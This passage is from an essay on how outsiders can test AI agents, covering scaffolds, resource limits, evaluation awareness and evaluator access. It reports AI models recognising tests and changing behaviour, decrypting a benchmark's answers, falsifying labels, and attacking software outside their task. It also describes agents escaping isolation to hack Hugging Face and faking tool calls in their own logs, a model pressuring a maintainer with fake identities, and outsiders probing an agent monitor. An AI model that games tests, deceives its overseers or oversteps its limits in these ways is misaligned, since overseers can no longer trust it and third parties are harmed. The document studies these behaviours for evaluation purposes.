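In simplified form, the model has to write:

```json
{"command": "refund 4471 --note \"cracked lid\""}
```

If a model leaves out a required backslash, its JSON is invalid and the scaffold rejects the action. This happened in 7.3% of Terminus-2 runs by the six mostly open-weight models, up to four times in one run. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus almost never made the mistake. Claude Code's native tool calling avoided it altogether.

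A rejection uses up one of the agent's steps but does not end the run. The six models solved almost as many tasks in Terminus-2 as in Claude Code, but they averaged 41 tool calls and 19 minutes per run, compared with 22.5 calls and 11 minutes in Claude Code. The JSON errors can explain only a little of this difference, since there were 45 of them across several hundred runs.

A stricter scaffold can turn the same kind of slip into a failed task. In *AGIBenchmark* (2026), 60 runs by one model ended because it wrote a tool call in XML-like tags that Ollama, a program for running models locally, did not recognize. The model usually used a format that Ollama could read, but a reply without a recognized tool call ended the run, so the model could not retry. The paper kept the scores and warned that they mainly reflect how well the model's format matched the software.

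Requiring JSON may lower some models' scores. *Natural Language Tools* (2025) had models write YES or NO beside the name of each tool instead of producing a JSON call, and accuracy rose from 69.1% to 87.5%. A YES is enough to choose `issue_refund`, but it doesn't supply the order number and amount that a real refund needs. Formats are also hard to compare fairly. According to *Notation Matters* (2026), model providers' tool-calling interfaces produce only JSON, so researchers have to describe any other format in the prompt, a setup that few deployed agents use.

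Testers can still use MCP despite these drawbacks, because the scaffold can translate between the model's format and MCP's. They can therefore give every agent the same tools without making every model write its actions in the same format.

### Memory and time

Coding agents install software, compile programs and run tests, so the machine they run on affects what they can do. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) began with a discrepancy between the company's own Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores and those on the public leaderboard.

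Terminal-Bench recommended an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system reserved this amount for the task's container and stopped the container as soon as it used more. The leaderboard ran on a service that allowed containers to exceed the amount briefly. If a task specified 2 GB of memory and the agent briefly needed 2.3 GB to run a test, the agent would lose the whole run on Anthropic's system but could continue on the leaderboard's.

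Anthropic then ran one Claude model in one scaffold under six resource settings. These three show the pattern:

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly as specified, strictly enforced | 5.8% | |
| Up to three times the specification | 2.1% | No clear difference |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Raising resources to as much as three times the specification mostly prevented crashes in runs that would have failed anyway. Raising them further increased the success rate by almost four points but reduced errors by only 1.6 points, so avoiding crashes explains less than half of the gain. The rest probably came from methods that needed more resources than the limit had allowed.

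One Terminal-Bench task requires the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models first install a large collection of Python packages, which can use up all the memory before they write any code. Others implement the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library. Both approaches can work under a generous memory limit, but a tight one favors the second, so two testers who set different limits could rank the same two models differently.

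The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where increasing memory fivefold raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems, each attempted ten times. Anthropic recommends being skeptical of leads under three points unless the setups are documented and match. The effect went in the same direction for several Claude models, but Anthropic did not rigorously test other companies' models. The experiment also doesn't show how often a difference in resources changes a ranking.

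Terminal-Bench has since changed its tasks in response to problems like these. In May, Terminal-Bench (2026) released a revision that altered 28 tasks, and some of the largest gains came from tasks that had failed because of mismatched resources. For version 4.0, the team followed Anthropic's method of running the tasks with far more resources than they needed, then choosing settings that did not affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which frontier models rarely or never reach.

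The version number now also shows whether old results are still usable. If the first number changes, for example because a task has more memory, testers have to run their agents again. If the second changes, they only need to rescore the old runs, and if the third changes, they can keep the old scores. Outsiders can therefore tell that scores from versions 3 and 4 are not comparable, even for a task with identical instructions.

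Harbor-Index uses much tighter time limits, typically 1.2 to 1.5 times what the fastest model needed. GPT-5.5 and Gemini ran out of time on about 11% of tasks, compared with 31% to 46% for a group of mostly open-weight models. Those models took longer on each step but did not take more steps. Some of the delay may come from the servers, because these models ran through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to other companies' hosts. The same model might score higher on faster servers.

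Whether server speed should affect an agent's score depends on the purpose of the test. Slow servers matter to a customer waiting for a refund, but not to a researcher who wants to know which problems a model can solve. Anthropic points out that a model provider can reserve hardware for its own evaluations, which outside testers cannot easily do. Its staff have also noticed that scores vary with the time of day, though they have not measured by how much.

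### A common scaffold or the product's own

Running every model in one scaffold helps show which model does better with the same software. Running each product in its own scaffold shows what its users are likely to get. The two methods can give very different scores. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standardized scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. The first score would understate what a Claude Code user gets, and crediting all of the second to the model would be misleading.

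A common scaffold may also suit one company's models better than another's. On a benchmark of live websites, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better with a scaffold called BrowserUse, while OpenAI models did better with one called SeeAct, so testing with only one of them would have favored one company. Scaffolds built for a particular benchmark usually beat a general-purpose one, in 11 of 12 comparisons on a set of software bugs and 9 of 12 on a test of reproducing research. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in most cases, so a tester who needs to cover many benchmarks may still prefer it.

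More tasks do not fix a poor choice of scaffold. Hardy and colleagues measure how reliably a benchmark ranks models on a scale from 0 to 1. With unlimited tasks and *k* scaffolds, the reliability is

*M* / (*M* + *F*/*k*)

where *M* is the variation due to lasting differences between models and *F* is the variation due to how well each model fits each scaffold. If *M* and *F* are equal, one scaffold gives a reliability of at most 1/2, two give 2/3 and four give 4/5. On the live-website benchmark, the estimated reliability was 0.148, and unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.153. That estimate rests on just two scaffolds, so the exact figure is uncertain.

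The same data rank complete agents much more reliably. Across nine benchmarks, reliability was 0.935 to 0.994 for fixed pairs of model and scaffold, compared with 0.148 to 0.841 for models alone. This helps a tester who wants to know which of two finished products scores higher on a benchmark, but it doesn't mean that the benchmark resembles the products' real use.

A third approach is to use the best result anyone has achieved with a model. For Terminal-Bench, the research group Epoch AI lists only each model's best-scoring scaffold on its leaderboard. This suits someone who wants to know whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, since a low score in a weak scaffold would be falsely reassuring. But the best of ten noisy results will usually be higher than the best of two, so the method favors models that more people have tried. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* adds that measuring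 frontier ability requires using leading products such as Claude Code, which makes results harder to reproduce and takes more engineering work.

For the refund agent, the shop's own scaffold is the one to test, and a tester can keep it in place while standardizing the environment. Harbor, for example, ran Codex and Terminus-2 on the same tasks with the same verifiers.

A fair test may require changes to the product. Dan and colleagues ran Claude Code and Codex with their web tools switched off. When they left the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs. In 25 of those 32, it downloaded the task's own repository, where it could have found the fix. Blocking the network protected the test but also removed a feature that programmers use every day.

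## Whether agents can tell a test from real use

A coding agent that finds its web tools switched off has reason to suspect it is being tested. If it then behaves differently, its score is weaker evidence about real use, even if the other tools, the customer and the hardware match the real ones. Premise 4 is the most vulnerable to this problem, because the better an agent is at spotting tests, the less a tester can infer from its good behavior in one.

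Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, but they measure three things under that name.

| What the tester measures | In the refund test |
|---|---|
| Recognition when asked | The model reads the transcript afterwards and answers that it came from a test |
| Awareness voiced unprompted | The model writes in its reasoning that order 4471 looks invented |
| Behavior that depends on awareness | The agent checks the customer's identity only because it expects someone to grade the run |

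*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which detecting a test, changing behavior because of it, and representing it internally varied partly independently. A high rate on one does not imply a high rate on the others.

### Asking the model

Most current measurements build on *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025). In that study, nine frontier models were given transcripts from a set of 1,000, compiled from 61 sources, and judged whether each came from a test or real use. They were scored by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks. The best model still did worse than a simple human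 baseline.

Li and colleagues tested 12 models, most of them newer, on 746 transcripts, choosing the questions that best brought out each model's ability. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each beat their predecessors. The study gives no separate score for agent tasks, and its mix of transcripts makes tests easier to tell from real use. Agent sessions make up 44% of the real transcripts but only 24% of the tests, so a model that labeled every agent session real and every chat a test would score 0.60.

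The writing style of the transcripts also affects the answers. In a separate experiment with real coding sessions, all six judges rated the sessions by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most realistic, so a judge may partly be reacting to the model that wrote the transcript. The wording of the question matters too. GPT-5.4 almost never said that a SWE-bench task was meant to measure performance, but it usually said that the same task came from a benchmark.

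In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tried to build agent tests that models could not recognize as tests. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used Petri, a tool in which one language model plays the user and the tools for another, and added a scaffold that copies Claude Code. Staff took tasks from their own real Claude Code sessions, ran them in this scaffold and asked three Claude models which of two transcripts was the test. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance.

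The models could still pick out tests that gave them a chance to sabotage safety research. They often cited the high stakes, which the real sessions lacked. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish test awareness that comes from the environment, such as from a fake-looking tool reply, from awareness that comes from the task itself. Better simulation can reduce the first kind, but an agent may reasonably doubt that anyone would give it a task as dramatic as some safety tests require. Differences in style may also have skewed the near-chance result in either direction, because the real sessions all came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged test runs it had produced itself.

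### Awareness in the model's reasoning

A model that recognizes a test when asked may never think about it while working. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, applied three measures to runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model classified each finished run. Monitors also searched the reasoning for remarks that the run might be an alignment test, which checks whether the model misbehaves, and for remarks about grading or oversight, which OpenAI calls metagaming.

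| Runs by GPT-5.2 | Classified as a test when asked | Mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| SWE-bench (coding agent) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| MonorepoBench (coding agent) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |

The zeros for the coding benchmarks are unsurprising because those benchmarks do not test alignment. The scheming tests are more worrying, because the classifier misclassified only about one of roughly 10,000 runs as real use. If GPT-5.2 behaved well whenever it could recognize a test, only about one of those runs would be informative. This is the worst case, since noticing a test while doing a task is harder than classifying a finished transcript when asked directly.

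How often a model says it might be in a test also depends on the model and on how much of its reasoning the tester can see. Across UK AISI's sabotage tests, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 17.1% of cases with reasoning switched on, compared with 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 never did, but Souly and colleagues could not read its reasoning. They found no sabotage by any of the models, so there was no misbehavior to compare between cases where a model mentioned a test and cases where it did not.

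In some tests, newer models more often voice awareness that they are being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra in six environments designed to reveal deception and sabotage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra voiced this awareness in 41.1% of samples at very high reasoning effort, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Astra's rate was 50.6% at maximum effort.

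In one of Apollo's tasks, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo had only three days for testing and concluded that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. Even if Astra had voiced awareness of being tested in half of these runs and falsified labels only in the other half, its rate in that other half would be 34 in 10,000, about a hundredth of Sol's. Voiced awareness alone therefore could not explain much of the improvement, but unvoiced awareness could, because it might be present in nearly every run.

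Some evidence suggests that models internally distinguish tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models, and it separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six. This shows that the models' internal activity contains the information, but it doesn't show that the models use it. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often voiced awareness of being tested.

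### Changes in behavior

The most direct way to find out whether awareness of being tested matters is to change what the agent believes while keeping the task the same. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with a task that offered agents a tempting shortcut. In half of the comparison, the prompt had one extra line: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

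| Model | Took the shortcut without the line | Took it with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line made little difference to Fable 5.1 but cut Fable 5.2's rate by about four-fifths. The experiment took only a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls the result very tentative. The experiment also doesn't show how often Fable 5.2 would suspect a test without the line. If it already suspected one in some of those runs, the difference in rate between an agent that suspects nothing and one that knows it is in a test would be larger than 27 points.

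Awareness can also make behavior worse. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web. In some cases, the model recognized the benchmark and decrypted its answers instead of doing the research. Its score in those cases would overstate its ability to find information, and it might not cheat when a customer asks a question that has no answer key.

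UK AISI faced the same uncertainty when it tested Astra on difficult cybersecurity tasks with simulated internet access. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked open-source software outside the task, for example by trying to get malicious code accepted. After the testers ruled out internet use more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nothing was real, the test would exaggerate the danger. But models from other companies had acted outside their task after wrongly describing parts of real systems as simulated, so the same reasoning could cause real harm.

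Some laboratories now look for such effects in the model's reasoning or internal activity. OpenAI uses the term "oversight gaming" for metagaming that appears to lead to an action and would undermine the meaning of the result. It acknowledges that a monitor reading the reasoning cannot establish that the metagaming caused the action. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator examine the model's internal activity during automated audits. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the investigator linked awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

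Researchers with access to a model's internals can suppress the activity associated with awareness of being tested, then rerun the test. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which such changes altered safety-relevant behavior. Outsiders who can only send requests to a commercial model cannot do this, but they can repeat peralice's experiment by adding one line to the prompt.

### What gives a test away

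Most of the cues that models report come from the task or its surroundings rather than the protocol. Williams and colleagues read the classifier's reasoning and found that it relied largely on obvious formats, such as exam-style questions or requests to produce a file called `solution.py`. One office task in the collection used by Li and colleagues included the line "We will also grade your final message". Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated this line as decisive evidence of a test, while GPT-5.4 reasoned that a real workplace might also review the result. UK AISI describes an agent that inferred it was in a sandboxed test from its surroundings and its knowledge of the institute's work.

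A refund test could contain similar cues, and a common interface affects them differently.

| Cue | In the refund test | Effect of a common interface |
|---|---|---|
| Message format | The agent calls `issue_refund` over MCP | Removes the cue if the real shop also uses MCP |
| Implausible tools | A tool called `refund_without_approval` | Makes it easier to copy the shop's real tool list |
| Grading | A score arrives with the refund confirmation | Adds the cue if the interface sends scores to the agent |
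| Default files | Every test has the same folders and a `solution.py` | May add the cue if the standard fixes the file layout |
| Invented data | The customer is Jane Doe, with one order and no earlier messages | None |
| Overly neat task | The complaint contains every detail and no irrelevant ones | None |
| Unusual stakes | A single refund could bankrupt the shop | None |

If real products and tests both use MCP, a tool call doesn't show an agent whether it is being tested. But the agent could recognize a test from conventions that appear only in tests. For example, CUBE's `cube/step` can return a score along with the result of a refund, which no payment service would do. Similarly, if a harness gives hundreds of tasks the same folder names, a model trained on those tasks could learn to recognize them. The tester can fix both problems by hiding the score and renaming the folders, while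 keeping the shared protocol.

A tester can also remove interface cues without a common standard by closely matching one product. UK AISI staff inspected the requests that Claude Code sent to Anthropic, then built a scaffold that copied Claude Code's tools, request patterns and management of the conversation history. Sonnet 4.5 judged the resulting transcripts less test-like than those from the original Petri 74% of the time. A common protocol would make this copying easier because the tester could request the tool list instead of working it out from the product's traffic. The tester would still have to invent believable customers and orders.

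### Continuing real sessions

Testers can also avoid artificial tasks by starting with real ones. Williams and colleagues take a conversation between a user and an earlier model, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next response. For the refund agent, the tester could keep last month's complaint and order lookup, then have a new model take the next step. The customer's spelling mistakes, irrelevant details and earlier messages would remain.

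In ChatGPT conversations, this nearly eliminated the difference in how often test and real conversations were labeled as tests. GPT-5.2's classifier labeled 5.12% of the continued conversations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ones. Many of the mislabeled real conversations seemed to come from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

The method also gave useful forecasts of misbehavior in a study of about 1.3 million conversations. When the rate of a behavior changed by at least half between models, the continued conversations predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same. The worst forecast was for using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search. This happened about 21 times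 as often as predicted, mainly because the test setup differed from the real one, even though the conversations were realistic.

An agent's next action depends on files and services as well as the conversation. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate tool responses in Codex sessions. They gave it the original trajectory, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some live services. When a judge compared a simulated continuation with the real one, it picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

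OpenAI later had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue 54,218 internal Codex tasks.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Original sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning showed awareness of a test | 9.6% | 2.8% | 0.76% |
| Serious misbehavior flagged | 34 tasks | 73 tasks | |

Both models continued the same tasks, so the choice of tasks cannot explain the difference between them. The comparison with the original sessions is harder to interpret because several models produced those sessions. Astra may have noticed faults in the simulation, or it may suspect tests more often than earlier models do, including in real use. In a direct comparison, a judge picked Astra's continuation as the real one 42.6% of the time, so the simulation was good but detectable. When OpenAI left out tasks in which either model voiced awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Voiced awareness is therefore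 unlikely to explain Astra's better result, but this check cannot rule out awareness that neither model expressed.

Testers also have less control over real sessions. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. A tester who wants to know how the refund agent handles a hidden instruction may have to write one, which brings back the risk that the agent recognizes the test.

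Privacy keeps most outsiders from using this method on the best data. Users' conversations can contain medical details, private code or a customer's address, and normally only the company that runs the service has access to those conversations. Even OpenAI, in its ChatGPT study, used only conversations from people who had allowed their data to be used to improve its models. It also removed identifying information and excluded business accounts.

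Outsiders can use public conversations instead. The WildChat collection dates from 2023 and 2024, when volunteers got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models continue 100,000 of these chats. The results correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Estimated rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. OpenAI cautions that people who volunteer their chats may leave out sensitive uses, and that habits have changed since the chats were collected.

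WildChat contains no agent sessions, and public collections of agent sessions are small. Li and colleagues assembled 145 sessions, mostly coding sessions that programmers had chosen to publish, while OpenAI had 54,218 tasks available. The published sessions don't include the programmers' files, so a new model can continue the conversation but cannot run the code. UK AISI avoided the privacy problem by using its own staff's sessions. This suits a coding agent that the institute already uses, but not a shop's refund agent, because that agent's real conversations belong to the shop and its customers.

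## What an outside tester needs besides a common interface

An outside tester would need the shop's agreement to use its customers' conversations, and for much else that a test requires, whatever interface the shop's agent had. For example, a tester can build a fake payment service for an MCP agent without asking anyone, but the shop still has to connect the service to the agent.

| What the tester needs | In the refund case | Who can supply it |
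|---|---|---|
| The agent as deployed | The shop's own prompt, refund policy and checks | The shop |
| A fixed, known version | The same model, prompt and tool code from the first complaint to the last | The shop and the model provider |
| Permission | Consent to send hostile messages and to publish the results | The shop, and sometimes the model provider |
| Full trajectories | Every tool call and result, with times | The shop, and the model provider for the model's reasoning |
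| Money | Model calls, engineers and reviewers | Ideally someone other than the shop |
| Containment | A sandbox that the agent cannot get out of | The tester |
| Unseen tasks | Complaints that nobody has used to train or tune the agent | The tester |

A common interface makes it easier to connect to the deployed agent, and a common log format makes trajectories easier to read, but neither helps much with the other needs in the table.

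### Which model answered

When Kapoor and colleagues built HAL, they found that some providers swap the model behind an unchanged address without notice. By default, forwarding services such as OpenRouter could also serve different quantizations of a model under the same name. Quantization stores a model's weights with less precision, which makes the model cheaper to run but can change its answers.

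Suppose a tester sends the refund agent 500 complaints over two weeks, and the provider replaces the model halfway through. If the old model overpays on 4% of complaints and the new one never does, the tester will report an overpayment rate of 2%, which is wrong for both. The MCP messages would not show the replacement, because they contain the tool calls but don't identify the model that made them.

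The tester couldn't reliably detect the change from the scores either. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in overpayments from 2% to 4%, the tester would need to run about 1,100 complaints before the change and another 1,100 after it. Those runs would cost roughly $4,000 at HAL's average of just under $2 each, and the tester still couldn't tell whether the provider had changed the model or the shop had edited its prompt.

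Committing to a dated version and announcing any change is much cheaper for the provider, but the tester then has to trust the provider. METR has relied on a developer's assurances in a similar way. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its measurements of GPT-5 were not misleading. If the agent uses an open-weight model, a tester can avoid this dependence by keeping a copy of the weights, though the shop would still have to freeze its prompt and tool code.

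### Answers that agents can look up

Kapoor and colleagues also read their agents' logs and found that many agents took shortcuts, such as searching for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, instead of solving the task. Suppose an agent can solve half of a benchmark's tasks without looking up answers, and finds published answers to a fifth of them. If the published answers are spread evenly over easy and hard tasks, its score will be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. On equally hard new tasks with no published answers, it would score 50%.

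Common formats add to this risk because they make tasks easy to find, download and run, including for a developer who wants to train on them. In Harbor's format, every task folder contains a solution, so anyone who publishes a complete task also publishes its answer. Blocking web access during the test stops the agent from looking up answers, but not from using answers that were in the model's training data.

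The usual reply is to publish the format and a few examples but keep the scored tasks private. The tester of the refund agent could publish the tool schemas and five sample complaints and hold back another 200. This keeps most of the benefit of a shared format, since the shop can check that its agent connects properly without seeing the hidden complaints.

But secrecy hides mistakes. Harbor's reviewers needed the tests and trajectories to see which hard tasks were broken. If the refund tester's verifier has a similar fault, the shop can't tell an unfair failure from a real one, so it can't point out the fault.

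A private test set also becomes less private with use. When a tester runs it on a hosted model, every complaint goes to the provider as a prompt, so the tester must trust the provider not to keep it or train on it. Changing the names and order numbers helps only a little if the trick in each complaint stays the same.

As a compromise, the tester can publish each set of tasks when a new one replaces it. Others can then check the old tasks for errors, and the tester can compare an agent's scores on old and new tasks of similar difficulty. If the agent solves 80% of 200 published tasks but only 60% of 200 hidden ones, the gap is more than four standard errors, which would be good evidence that the published tasks had leaked. The tester has to pay for new tasks each time, and a common format reduces only the cost of packaging them.

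### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation got around their isolation, coordinated with one another and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, also a safety research group, to investigate. Their report is the most detailed public account of what outside investigators of agents can obtain through negotiation.

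For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and agreed to answer seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were out of scope, as was whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the full account of what happened before and after the attack comes from OpenAI.

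The investigators mainly received a copy of a message board that the agents had improvised, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen this way cannot show how many agents saw the plan and stayed out of it. After the investigators pointed out limits in the data, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for agents that had used the board.

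They then checked how complete the records were by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking in the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They estimated that their records covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The check worked because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events, much like the second log that exposed missing tool calls in Khatchadourian's experiment.

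The transcripts did not record when each action happened, so the investigators reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI had retrieved. A common log format could have made this work unnecessary, but only if it required a time for every action, which ATIF does not.

A common format would not have helped detect false entries, because a faked tool call can be validly formatted. More than 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had deliberately faked, so that the record showed a different command from the one that ran. The fakes that the investigators found were small and easy to spot. But a tester who wants to detect faked calls needs a second record that the agent cannot change.

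Wijk and colleagues describe access that relied on OpenAI staff, not on a common interface. The staff assembled the files, answered questions and supplied more data on request. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems directly.

This case counts against premise 1 as a general rule about outside inquiries. The investigators established from records, without a sandbox of their own, how the agents had worked together and why many of them joined the attack. But they knew where to look because the damage had already happened, and they could not learn from the records how the agents would respond to something new.

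The investigators would have had to rerun the agents to learn that. They couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed even to its own researchers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in such incidents and analyze their training data. Premise 1 therefore holds for predictions about new situations, but records can be enough to explain a known failure.

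### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's next major inquiry, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was even further from a sandbox test. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, which includes training metrics, figures on computing power, benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts and interviews with staff. Very little of this would pass between an agent and its tools, so a standard such as MCP could not have delivered it.

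Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment required the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and included about 15 interviews. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it, which is harder because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

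Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on December 4 because the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White acknowledged that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by December 11.

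Byrne's request suggests a possible compromise in which a second body sees the full evidence in confidence and tells the public whether it agrees. The refund tester could similarly show another evaluator the trajectories that the shop will not publish. This would guard against an honest mistake by the first evaluator, but it would not help if the shop had withheld the same runs from both.

### Permission to publish

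METR's other reviews had different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but made no redactions.

Access on such terms has not stopped METR from criticizing the company. In a May review, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

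These reviews are good evidence that a developer sometimes permits criticism, but weaker evidence that it always does, because a review that a company vetoed might never become known. Even without a veto, the hope of being invited back can affect what evaluators write. Wijk and colleagues say that knowing their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders influenced some of their drafting and redaction choices, although they stand by their conclusions. An evaluator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about this.

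### What the inquiries mean for "precondition"

METR's record suggests that outsiders can test an agent without a common interface, which makes the strict reading of the claim hard to defend. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Later, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for ways past the system that monitors its internal agents. Bot Mutiny reports that they found vulnerabilities, and that OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected production.

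The monitoring exercise comes close to refuting the strict reading, since outsiders tested a developer's private system after the developer gave them access. However, they tested only the monitor, not the agents. The equivalent in the refund case would be attacking the shop's limit on refunds without testing how the agent decides what to pay. Still, none of these inquiries shows a willing developer and a well-funded tester failing because they lacked a common interface.

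The inquiries are consistent with a more modest claim, that common interfaces make outside tests cheaper and therefore more frequent. A team the size of METR's at Anthropic could complete only four or five eleven-week assessments a year. Thousands of shops may want someone to test their refund agents, and no evaluator can spend that long on each. A common interface would help most with these smaller agents, whose developers are willing to have them tested but cannot spare engineers to build a connection.

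### Money and containment

Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 in model credits over their six days, roughly ten times the cost of all of HAL's runs. OpenAI supplied the credits for free, and METR took no payment. OpenAI also raised the investigators' rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Without this help, they could not have read most of the evidence in the time they had.

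The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, which was also one of the models involved in the attack and accounted for about 5% of the agents. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. An independent tester may therefore need a model from a different company to read the logs, and permission to send that company the data.

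Testers are responsible for containing the agents they test, and failures can harm people who never agreed to take part. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities during a UK AISI test to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. UK AISI says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm. METR (2026) says an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

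Testers also have to keep attackers out. In March, attackers stole a METR key for public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. But an evaluator that holds unreleased models or private logs is an attractive target, so a developer can reasonably ask about its security before sharing anything. Common sandbox commands, such as OpenSandbox's, do not provide that security, and smaller testers may find it harder to afford than an adapter.

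### What official bodies ask for

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several AI companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the pledge as a commitment to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Some auditors may therefore start work before those standards exist.

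According to these descriptions, the accord requires an auditor to be in place by a set deadline. It does not set an interface for the auditor's tests or a format for the logs, so each company can negotiate both. Anthropic has chosen to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. It also lists what evaluators should have, including expertise and financial independence from the company. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic wrote them and picks the evaluators.

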